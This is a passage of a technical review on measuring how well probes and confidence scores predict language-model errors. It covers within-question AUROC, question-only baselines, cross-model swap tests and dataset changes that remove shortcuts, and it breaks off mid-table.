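Garg applies this formula to other performance measures, but it also works for AUROC. With AQE as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the probes of Seo and colleagues cover 31% of the headroom on Mintaka, 35% on HotpotQA, 35% on ParaRel and 50% on Explain. ParaRel is no longer the dataset where the probe adds least. A ceiling of 1 is probably too high where the model often guesses, which would make these shares too low. A weak encoder sets the floor too low, which makes a probe look better than it is.

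Conditional gains also depend on the headroom. In one of Garg's experiments, small models had to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data became noisier, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states still supplied about 95% of the available gain, so the drop doesn't show that they represented less.

Garg also set floors for well-known probes by training classifiers on word and letter patterns in the text. One set of probes predicts a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only the text of the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. The users in these conversations were role-played and given lines that revealed the attribute, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the chatbot represents it. Probes for whether a statement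 is true did better relative to their floor. When Garg trained the text classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97.

Where there is no single obvious baseline, Garg recommends reporting several, each including the one before. This would suit the dispute over fame. Each subject in Explain has one of eight category labels, such as sports or history. A first baseline could use the category, a second could add a measure of fame, such as the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, and a third could add sBERT's vector. Readers who regard fame as part of the question could then compare the probe with the second or third baseline, while those who regard fame as a sign of what the model knows could compare the probe with the first.

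## What changes when a detector must separate right from wrong answers to the same question?

AQE and the other question-only baselines depend on an encoder or a list of features, and either can miss a cue. Repeated sampling avoids this problem. Language models usually generate tokens partly at random, so researchers can ask a model the same question ten times and often get both right and wrong answers. They compare each right answer only with wrong answers to the same question. The topic, format and fame of the subject are the same for both answers, so none of them can help a detector tell the two apart.

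A question-only baseline gives all ten answers to a question the same score. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is therefore a tie, so the baseline's within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, no matter how good its encoder is.

### Splitting the pooled score

Ordinary AUROC pools the answers to all questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it into two parts. Suppose a model gives R_q right and W_q wrong answers to question q, and R right and W wrong answers in total. There are R × W pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and R_q × W_q of them come from question q. The share of pairs that come from the same question is therefore

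λ = Σ R_q W_q / (R W).

Let "within" be the AUROC on these same-question pairs and "between" the AUROC on all other pairs. Every pair belongs to one group or the other, so the pooled score is their weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between.

Most benchmarks have only one answer per question. In these benchmarks, either R_q or W_q is zero for every question, so λ is zero and the pooled AUROC includes no same-question comparisons. Even a pooled AUROC of 0.95 would not show that the detector can tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

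*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The model gets nine answers right on the first question and one right on the second. A detector scores every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0.

| Pairs | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers from question 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Both answers from question 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
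| Right answer from 1, wrong answer from 2 | 81 | 81 |
| Right answer from 2, wrong answer from 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All pairs | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the detector scores 0.5 on each question separately. Here λ is 0.18, which is unusually high because there are only two questions. With Q questions and the same number of answers to each,

λ = (1/Q) × (average of p_q(1 − p_q)) / (m(1 − m)),

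where p_q is the model's accuracy on question q and m is its average accuracy. The fraction after 1/Q is never greater than 1, so λ is at most 1/Q. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, same-question pairs make up at most 0.1% of the total, whether the model answers each question ten times or a thousand times. Researchers who sample many answers must therefore report the within-question score separately, because it barely affects the pooled one.

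### Confidence scores also rank questions

Zhou and colleagues tested several confidence scores, using five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They calculated AUROC separately for pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question and for pairs from different questions. One score was the logit gap, the difference between the logits of the top-ranked and twentieth-ranked tokens, averaged over the whole answer. Its AUROC was 0.801 on different-question pairs but only 0.583 on same-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was still 0.799 because different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total.

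Much of a confidence score's AUROC can come from differences between questions. All four scores that Zhou and colleagues tested did better on pairs of answers to different questions than on pairs of answers to the same question. This held for every model and dataset, though the difference was not always statistically clear.

The within-question score also depends on how researchers average it. The decomposition counts every pair equally, so a question with five right and five wrong answers (25 pairs) has more weight than one with nine right and one wrong (9 pairs). Counting every question equally instead raises the logit gap's average from 0.583 to 0.615. For one model, Gemma 4-26B, it raises the score from 0.498 (no signal) to 0.568 (a weak signal).

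### A probe that recognised the problem

Bulut applied the within-question test to a published claim that a probe can predict success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. He used a public dataset in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. His reconstruction of the probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84.

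For the within-question test, he kept the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, which contained 94% of all failures. On these problems, the same probe scored 0.496 when he weighted problems by their number of failures and 0.515 when he counted every pair equally, and neither score differs detectably from chance. He repeated the test and found no detectable signal at any of nine later points, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning.

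The pooled score also fell as the model wrote more, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens onwards. A probe that tracked the progress of an attempt should have improved as the model wrote more of its reasoning. Bulut suggests that the earliest hidden states still mostly reflect the problem and that this information fades as the model writes, which fits both results. He obtained the hidden states by running the recorded text through a compressed copy of the model, which may have lost some detail.

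A probe trained on pooled data may not learn how attempts at the same problem differ, so Bulut also trained one on those differences alone, by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training. This probe was still at chance after four tokens and reached only 0.556 after 32. When he trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three stood out, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens, but those three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning first.

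These results cover only mathematics problems and one small model, so they don't rule out an early signal in other subjects or models. But they show that a detector can reach a pooled AUROC of 0.85 with no detectable ability to judge individual attempts.

### Difficulty, or what the model knows?

Bulut also tested a predictor that reads neither the question nor the answer. It scores each attempt by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. On 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Published AUROCs for probes on reasoning models range from 0.79 to 0.95, and Bulut concludes that problem difficulty alone could produce such figures.

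A model's success rate on a problem is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it depends on both the question and the model. The rate is high when the problem is easy for everyone, but also when this particular model has learned the method. The 0.873 therefore doesn't measure how well someone could predict errors from the wording of the questions. A text classifier might do much worse, as ModernBERT did on MedQA with an AUROC of 0.53.

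The within-question test has the same ambiguity. It removes everything that stays constant across attempts, including whether the model has stored the fact. A probe that reads the last position of the prompt gets the same hidden state before every attempt, so its within-question AUROC must be 0.5 even if it detects stored facts perfectly. If the model answers correctly if and only if it has stored the fact, every question gets only right or only wrong answers, and there are no right-wrong pairs to compare.

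A within-question score of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence that a detector cannot judge a particular answer. It is much weaker evidence that the detector uses topic or format. It is no evidence of this in hallucination prediction, where 0.5 is the only possible score.

For datasets with one answer per question, Bulut recommends testing what a detector adds to a question-only baseline, much as conditional probing does. His own baseline used each problem's difficulty rating, its topic, a few counts from its text, and which of two models was answering. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 33 test answers, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the true gain could be zero or quite large.

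### Signals that appear as the answer develops

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found a signal that separates right from wrong answers to the same logic puzzle before the answers state a conclusion. Using the first 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). A baseline using token probabilities and facts about the question did so in 52%.

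Much of the signal seems to come from how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. It may have detected that the model was rushing to an answer, which resembles the short wrong attempts in Bulut's data. A simple classifier that read only the words in the same 48 tokens did equally well, scoring 75% on the held-out pairs, so the information was also available in the text.

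The result has also not carried over to other settings so far. In the looped-model study, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 57% on the logic puzzles with a related model. Both uncertainty intervals include 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Zhou and colleagues found that the logit gap near the start of an answer was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, while the gap near the end did better. This makes sense if the model's answer is often determined late in the response. Using only the tokens of the final answer gave a within-question AUROC of 0.633, averaged over models and datasets, so even the late signal was modest.

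### Three detectors that read complete answers

Trained detectors that use the hidden states of the whole answer score considerably higher. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) compare their detector, LOTUS, with two earlier ones, HARP and ACT-ViT, in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*. LOTUS summarises the hidden states of nine layers over all the answer's tokens and compresses them to 896 numbers for a classifier. The tests used ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP. Each TyDiQA-GP question comes with a passage containing the answer.

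Each cell gives the pooled AUROC, followed by the within-question AUROC:

| Model and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.775 / 0.678 | 0.854 / 0.785 | 0.878 / 0.821 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.796 / 0.678 | 0.891 / 0.835 | 0.892 / 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 / 0.827 | 0.828 / 0.819 | 0.879 / 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750 / 0.759 | 0.794 / 0.805 | 0.825 / 0.813 |

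On TruthfulQA, all three detectors lose between 6 and 12 points when they are scored only on comparisons between answers to the same question. Sharma and colleagues reasonably take HARP's larger loss as a sign that it relies more on differences between questions. On TyDiQA-GP, the within-question score is close to the score across all questions, and is sometimes higher. This can happen when a detector ranks the answers to each question well but gives the answers to some questions higher scores overall for reasons unrelated to correctness. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much the question contributes.

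Many methods that need no labelled training data give all ten answers to a question the same score, for instance by measuring how much the answers disagree, so their within-question AUROC is always 0.5. Perplexity scores each answer separately from its token probabilities, but Sharma and colleagues don't report its within-question AUROC.

The scores above 0.8 are good evidence that these detectors use more than the question. However, the within-question test doesn't remove cues in the answer text. Sharma and colleagues marked an answer right if it was similar enough to a reference answer, so they may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their length or wording. LOTUS could pick up on length because one of its summaries is the largest value of each hidden-state entry across the answer's tokens, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a large value. Whether it does is unknown,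 but comparing only answers of similar length to the same question would help check.

Repeated sampling also creates a shortcut if researchers split the data by answer instead of by question. With ten answers per question and a random 75% of all answers in the training set, about 94% of questions have answers in both the training and test sets. A detector can then memorize which questions the model tends to get wrong. HARP's published code uses this kind of random split. On NQ-Open, with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, HARP's AUROC was 0.810 with this split and 0.677 when all answers to a question stayed in the same set.

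### The same calculation for topics

Researchers with only one answer per question can apply the decomposition to topics instead. With rᵢ and wᵢ again standing for topic i's shares of the right and wrong answers, the share of pairs from the same topic is

λ = Σ rᵢwᵢ,

and the pooled AUROC is again λ × within-topic + (1 − λ) × between-topic. Only the between-topic part can reward a detector for recognising the topic.

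The detector in the earlier two-topic example scored 0.86 mostly by recognising the topic. Its within-topic AUROC is 0.70, which describes its real skill much better. There are usually plenty of same-topic pairs for this calculation. In HalluTruthQA, which covers four subjects, they make up about a quarter of all pairs.

Within-topic AUROC can also reflect differences between questions on the same topic, which the within-question test removes. A detector that detects that the model has stored facts about Abraham Lincoln, but not about most other historical figures, can rank the model's answers about Lincoln above its other history answers.

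The drawback is that cues within a topic remain. Suppose half the history questions are about famous battles and half are about minor rulers, and the model answers 90% of the battle questions and 70% of the ruler questions correctly. A classifier that only distinguishes battles from rulers has an AUROC of 0.66 within history. Question format can have the same effect if a topic mixes yes/no questions with open ones.

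Grouping questions by both topic and format removes more of these cues, but the smaller groups leave fewer pairs. With G groups of equal size, at most 1/G of all pairs come from the same group. If each group contains a single question, the calculation becomes the within-question test and again needs several answers to each question.

### Questions that drop out and answers no user sees

A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong provides no pairs of right and wrong answers, so it doesn't count towards the within-question score. Zhou and colleagues had 1,290 combinations of model and question, and only 865 had both right and wrong answers. They also scored how well the logit gap ranked questions by the model's accuracy on them, using a measure similar to AUROC. This ranking score fell from 0.740 on all questions to 0.666 on those with both right and wrong answers, where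 its advantage over the logit gap's within-question score was no longer statistically clear. Some of the apparent advantage of confidence scores at ranking questions therefore came from the very easy and very hard questions that the within-question score leaves out.

Drawing more samples produces both right and wrong answers for some of these questions. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, four samples have a 19% chance of including a wrong answer, and ten have a 40% chance. But more sampling doesn't help when a model repeats the same misconception every time. Such errors are particularly hard for users to spot, because asking again gives the same answer. Sharma and colleagues kept questions the model never answered correctly in their test set, but these affect only the pooled score.

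The remaining wrong answers come from questions the model can also answer correctly, at least by luck. Some are slips caused by random sampling and might not occur if the model always chose its most likely token. Sharma and colleagues generated ten alternative answers to each question, but a user would normally see only one. A detector could do well by recognising unlikely alternatives that no user would have received.

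Lucky guesses limit how high a detector can score. If a model picks "yes" or "no" at random, it will give both right and wrong answers to the same question, but it has no information about which are right. Even a detector that recognised every guess would score 0.5 on such questions. Testing only the answer that a user would see avoids unrealistic samples, but leaves one answer per question, so λ is zero again.

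## Does a model's own internal state predict its errors better than another model's does?

A probe on model A's hidden states might predict A's errors because those states reflect which facts A has stored, or because they reflect how hard the question is for any model. The swap test compares these explanations. Researchers record which questions A answers correctly, then train two probes to predict A's errors, one on A's hidden states and the other on model B's hidden states for the same questions. If the probe on B does as well, the useful signal is available without A's hidden states.

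B can be as large as A, so the comparison is fairer than one with the small encoder behind AQE. The test also keeps information about stored facts, which within-question AUROC removes. But a more capable B may represent the question better than A does, which can hide information that only A has. Running the test in both directions, with each model predicting the other's errors, helps reveal this problem.

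### Why the test needs disagreements

Models tend to get the same questions right, which can make the two probes look equal even when they use different information. Suppose A and B each answer half the questions correctly, and on 80% of the questions they are both right or both wrong. Suppose also that a probe detects only whether B will be right, and does so perfectly. It gives a high score to 80% of the questions A gets right and 20% of those A gets wrong, so it predicts A's errors with an AUROC of 0.80, using B's knowledge as a substitute for A's, which it has no access to.

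On the other 20% of questions, B is right exactly when A is wrong. The same probe ranks every pair in the wrong order and scores 0. A classifier that reads only the difficulty of the question would score about 0.5 if the two models are equally good at questions of each difficulty. Only information specific to A, including the topics it is good at, can raise the score above 0.5.

### *Masked by Consensus*

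Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the swap test on such disagreements. They describe a hidden state h as

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private,

where ⊕ joins a public and a private part. These correspond roughly to question-side and model-side information.

The researchers used three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and later added Qwen-3-32B. Three datasets test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its articles) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The probes took as input the hidden state at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer. For each target model, the researchers compared the probe on that model's own hidden states with the best probe on another model's.

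Two models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. The researchers trained the probes on all questions and used the disagreements only for testing. If they had trained on disagreements alone, a probe on model B could have learned to detect when B was right and predict that the other model was wrong.

The table shows the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best other probe, averaged over layers. Each cell gives the result on all questions, then on disagreements.

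| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 / +0.023 | +0.018 / +0.034 | +0.021 / +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 / +0.032 | 0.000 / +0.018 | −0.012 / +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 / +0.016 | −0.010 / +0.015 | −0.007 / +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 / 0.000 | −0.010 / +0.022 | −0.006 / +0.015 |

On all questions, only Gemma's own probe had a clear advantage over probes on other models' hidden states. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so they may simply represent questions better. On disagreements, a model's own probe did better in 11 of the 12 cases. This advantage was statistically significant for every model on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka. All nine factual comparisons were significant before the researchers added the 32B model as a stronger competitor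 to the smaller models.

The advantage is nearly absent in the early layers and grows from about layer 10 or 15. This fits the idea that the model retrieves a stored fact as it processes the question. Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA is 0.081 at the best layer.

The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe covers about 5% of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect 1, not that it scores five points higher. Working backwards from these shares gives AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the three smaller models' own probes on factual disagreements, averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. On all questions, these probes scored around 0.75 to 0.80. So the signal, if it is private to the model, does little to separate right from wrong answers in the cases where it matters most.

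Labelling errors may cause some of this weakness. If a marking program mislabels 2% of each model's answers, independently for each model, about a sixth of the apparent disagreements are really agreements. These would pull both probes' scores towards 0.5.

The gap between the probes also has two possible causes. A's hidden states may contain information about A, which raises the score of the probe on A. Or B's hidden states may contain information about B, which lowers the score of the probe on B because B's successes are misleading on these questions. Either cause would mean that a model's hidden states carry information specific to that model, but only the first would help detect A's errors.

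Ashuach and colleagues consider the objection that disagreements are just harder to predict. They reply that this would affect both probes equally, whereas the probes on other models deteriorate more. They do deteriorate more, but the difference is small. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the implied scores fall by about 21 points for Gemma's own probe and 23 for the best probe on another model.

### Why mathematics might differ

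No model's own probe had an advantage on MATH disagreements, where the differences ranged from −0.011 to −0.004. On GSM1K, other models' probes mostly did better, by as much as 0.145 at the best layer, but each pair of the three smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can read. The timing of the probe is another possible explanation. For factual questions, the models wrote at most 32 tokens, so recall probably determined early on whether the answer was correct. For mathematics they wrote up to 2,048, so an error could occur long after the probe had read the question. A model might gain private information about such an error only while writing its answer.

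To test how much of the prediction comes from the names and nouns in a question, the researchers also replaced each question with a sentence that only listed them, gave this to the target model and trained a new probe on the model's hidden states. The new probe kept 54% of the original probe's lead over chance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH. On GSM1K it fell to chance, since words like "savings account" give little information about the calculation. The new probe still read the target model's hidden states, and a name can prompt a model to recall what it has stored about a person, so the result doesn't show that the text alone was enough.

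### Qwen and Llama predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no advantage for self-prediction when they fine-tuned whole models instead of training probes. They tested Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each model learned from about 10,000 marked responses to predict either its own errors or the other's. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the response. These are the AUROCs:

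| Predictor | Whose errors | Question only | With the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

The paper's headline comparison uses accuracy instead. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would do just as well. The AUROCs are better evidence, and they show that Qwen has a three-point advantage at predicting its own errors, while Llama has none.

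Seeing the response helps Qwen more than Llama, whichever model wrote it. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which lets it check whether an answer is true. Checking an answer doesn't require access to the model that gave it, so this version provides little evidence about self-knowledge.

A model may even be at a disadvantage when checking its own answers, because it is likely to accept a mistake it has just made. The same paper compares five smaller models that had no training for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, but it did worst on its own answers (0.794, against 0.819 to 0.844 on the other models' answers).

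### The test in 2022

The swap test predates both papers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly. The models might have been learning only how hard a question is in general, so the researchers checked this using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text.

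On the 650 TriviaQA questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. These differences are consistent with each model using its own internal state, but each had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers. A could have learned from this record that it was good at sport questions, for example, without any access to its internal state.

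In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained both models on the same record. B predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.872, while A predicted B's errors with an AUROC of 0.846. Both models predicted A's errors with an AUROC of 0.863. Results were similar on just the questions where the models differed. The researchers called the evidence mixed but encouraging. The design is still sound, though the models are now far out of date.

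### How far the findings agree

One model may be a better predictor, or one model's errors may be easier to predict. Averaging over both directions largely cancels out these differences. The table uses the published figures to compare the average AUROC for predicting a model's own errors with the average for predicting the other model's errors.

| Pair | Predictor sees | Own errors | Other's errors | Difference |
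|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath's A and B | question | 0.868 | 0.855 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | question | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | question | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | question | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | response too | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | response too | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

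All four question-only comparisons slightly favour self-prediction. Each difference is small enough to be noise, and the last two question-only rows share a model, so they aren't fully independent. But this pattern would be expected if models had a little private information that agreement mostly hides. Both comparisons that include the response favour prediction by another model, which fits the idea that models tend to accept their own mistakes as correct.

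The two 2026 papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that another model predicts errors about as well on a full dataset. Xiao and colleagues don't report results on disagreements, the questions that only one of the two models gets right, which is where Ashuach and colleagues found their effect. MMLU also mixes factual recall with reasoning, and its multiple-choice format lets models guess. If two models guess independently among four options, exactly one will be right 37.5% of the time, and neither hidden state could predict which. Scoring the fine-tuned predictors on factual disagreements would show whether these differences in method explain the remaining conflict.

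Tests of other kinds of self-prediction have also given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how their own and each other's behaviour would change with the prompt, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. But the model writes these explanations, so this result doesn't show what a probe could read from its internal state before it answers.

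### The case for predicting errors anyway

Many practical uses need only a good prediction of a model's errors, whether or not it relies on private information. For example, a company might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or a service might pass questions the model may get wrong to a person.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built a system of the first kind. For each question, it picks the model with the highest value of

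p̂ − λc,

where p̂ is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, the system matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On GSM8K, it could simply choose one cheap model, which scored 94.5% for $0.34, while the most expensive option scored 94.4% for $2.40. No prediction about individual questions was needed there.

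The probes in this system made their forecasts from hidden states, but a classifier that only counted words was sometimes nearly as good. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems, the classifier's AUROC was 0.84 and the probe's was 0.90. For another model, the classifier did slightly better (0.83 against 0.81). On mathematics, the probes usually had a clearer lead. A text classifier also has a practical advantage, since it can choose a model without first running the question through every candidate.

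Training on several models' records can improve error prediction. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.867, up from 0.835 when trained only on its own record. With at most 5% of answers allowed to be wrong, using this predictor to decide when Llama3-70B should answer let it answer 30% more questions than using Llama's own confidence scores. The predictor saw Llama's responses, though, so one that saw only the questions would probably gain less.

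### When the topics or the model change

Suppose a model answers 80% of history questions and 20% of science questions correctly. A service uses a predictor that recognises only the topic, so it lets the model answer history questions and passes science questions to a person. With equal numbers of each, 80% of the model's answers are right, compared with 50% if it answered everything. Because the predictor relies on past patterns, it can fail as soon as those patterns change.

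If users start asking only about history, the service answers every question and catches none of the errors. The predictor's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.50, although the model hasn't changed.

Now suppose the users stay the same, but the developer replaces the model with one that gets 60% of history questions and 90% of science questions right. The service still answers only history questions, so 60% of its answers are right, compared with 75% if it answered everything. The predictor's AUROC is now 0.30, which is worse than guessing. To make it useful again, someone has to mark a new set of answers and retrain it. A probe on the old model's hidden states would need retraining too, because the new model may represent the same information differently.

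Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured what happens when the topics change. They trained a text classifier and a hidden-state probe on TriviaQA to predict the errors of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested both on other questions:

| Test questions | Question text | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.630 | 0.722 |
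| Olympic medals | 0.623 | 0.680 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.528 | 0.858 |
| GSM8K | 0.558 | 0.534 |

The text classifier did better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models tested, but for Llama 3.1 8B it lost most of its advantage over chance on other datasets. The researchers take this as evidence that the hidden states contain a signal about the model's own ability. They may be right, but the comparison changed the classifier as well as the input. The text baseline used logistic regression, while the probe used the direction between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, a method that may be less prone to fitting peculiarities of TriviaQA. They also didn't try another language model's hidden states, which might have transferred just as well.

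Even the same model can become harder to predict when its reasoning effort changes. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort and trained a separate probe for each. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so the model's internal state still contained much of the signal, but in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

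The probe's predictions also matched human difficulty less closely as reasoning effort rose. On a set of competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, the correlation between the predictions and the ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. A predictor that relies on what people find hard would therefore become less useful as the model got better at hard problems.

On a new dataset, a predictor can also rank answers well but give inaccurate probabilities. The predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models' MMLU responses ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both. But its probabilities were off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the other. If a service answered only when the predicted chance of success was above 90%, its error rate would then differ from the predicted one. Adjusting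 the probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced their average error to 3.1 points.

### A forecast is not self-knowledge

Predicting a model's errors from its past results doesn't show that the model's internal state indicates when it will be wrong. Similarly, a teacher who has marked a pupil's past exams can often predict which questions the pupil will get wrong, even if the pupil can't tell which answers are unreliable.

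*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines experiments in which models learn to report on their own hidden states. For one type of label derived from those states, probes that read only the input to the first layer predicted the label at least as well as the models did. Because the labels were predictable before the model had done any processing, it could report them correctly without inspecting its later states.

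A clear advantage in the swap test would not show that the model uses the information, because a probe can pick up a signal that has no effect on what the model writes. Ashuach and colleagues suggest changing the hidden state along the direction that predicts correctness and checking whether the model's answers become more or less accurate. One could also check whether the same change affects how often the model says "I don't know", to test whether it can recognize what it knows.

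## Which changes to a dataset remove the shortcuts, and at what cost?

A question-only baseline or a swap test measures a shortcut but leaves it in the dataset. Researchers can also change the dataset. They can delete questions that are easy to guess, test on topics that the detector never saw in training, balance right and wrong answers within each topic, or write questions that have only one valid answer. All of these changes reduce the amount of data or take extra work, and some make the results harder to interpret.

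### Deleting questions that are easy to guess

Seo and colleagues removed the comparison questions from HotpotQA because these offer only two possible answers. AQE, the score of their question-only baseline, then fell from 0.701 to 0.554 for LLaMA-3-8B, a loss of almost three-quarters of the baseline's lead over chance. The format cue must therefore have been strong. The paper's conflicting accuracy figures allow either 0.57 or 0.67 for it, and the real value is probably closer to 0.67. The change removed perhaps a fifth of the questions, and the reduced dataset can't be used to test how well a detector works on comparisons.

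In Mintaka they removed the yes/no questions and those with numerical answers, together about 21% of the dataset. This had a much smaller effect. Going by the accuracies they report, the AUROC of a classifier that used only the answer type would fall from 0.57 to 0.51, but AQE fell only from 0.667 to 0.641. Most of the information sBERT extracts from Mintaka's questions therefore seems to have little to do with the answer type. The filter also left in questions that compare two named things, many of which a filter on the question's wording would remove.

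Deleting the numerical questions is harder to justify. They aren't easy to guess, and LLaMA-3-8B did worst on them, so users need a detector most for these questions. The paper also gives the model's accuracy after the deletion as 49.7%, but its accuracy was at least 55% on every answer type that remained, so these figures can't describe the same answers.

### Testing on unseen topics

A classifier can't learn the error rate of a topic missing from its training data. Seo and colleagues therefore trained on 15 of ParaRel's relations and tested on the other 16. For Mintaka and Explain, they trained on books, films, music and sports, and tested on the remaining topics, such as history and politics. The table gives AUROCs before and after each change, along with each dataset's own AQE.

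| Dataset and change | AQE, 8B | Probe, 8B | AQE, 70B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, unseen topics | 0.826 → 0.576 | 0.888 → 0.703 | 0.860 → 0.533 | 0.899 → 0.687 |
| HotpotQA, no comparisons | 0.701 → 0.554 | 0.806 → 0.732 | 0.638 → 0.546 | 0.744 → 0.694 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.667 → 0.641 | 0.771 → 0.757 | 0.658 → 0.644 | 0.764 → 0.755 |
| Mintaka, the same plus unseen topics | 0.667 → 0.616 | 0.771 → 0.728 | 0.658 → 0.588 | 0.764 → 0.710 |
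| Explain, unseen topics | 0.694 → 0.619 | 0.847 → 0.686 | 0.677 → 0.577 | 0.837 → 0.666 |

The baseline's accuracy fell most on ParaRel, where the models' own accuracy varies widely between relations. What the baseline had learned about the first 15 relations was nearly useless on the others. On those other relations, it predicted whether the 8B model was right with 55.1% accuracy, while always predicting that the model was right would have given 60.5%.

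AQE was still above 0.5 in every case. sBERT gives similar texts similar vectors, so a classifier trained on questions about films may learn patterns that also work for video games. Famous names may also be recognisable on any topic. Testing on unseen topics therefore weakens the topic cue but may not remove it.

### Does the model-side share grow?

Seo and colleagues report that the gap between the probe and AQE is larger in the refined datasets. They take this to mean that a probe uses more model-side information when the question-side cues are weaker. The next table checks this for the 8B model, using the full set of changes for Mintaka. The last column estimates the AUROC that the model-side signal would have on its own, using the earlier calculation, which assumes bell curves and unrelated signals.

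| Dataset | Gap | Implied model-side AUROC |
|---|---|---|
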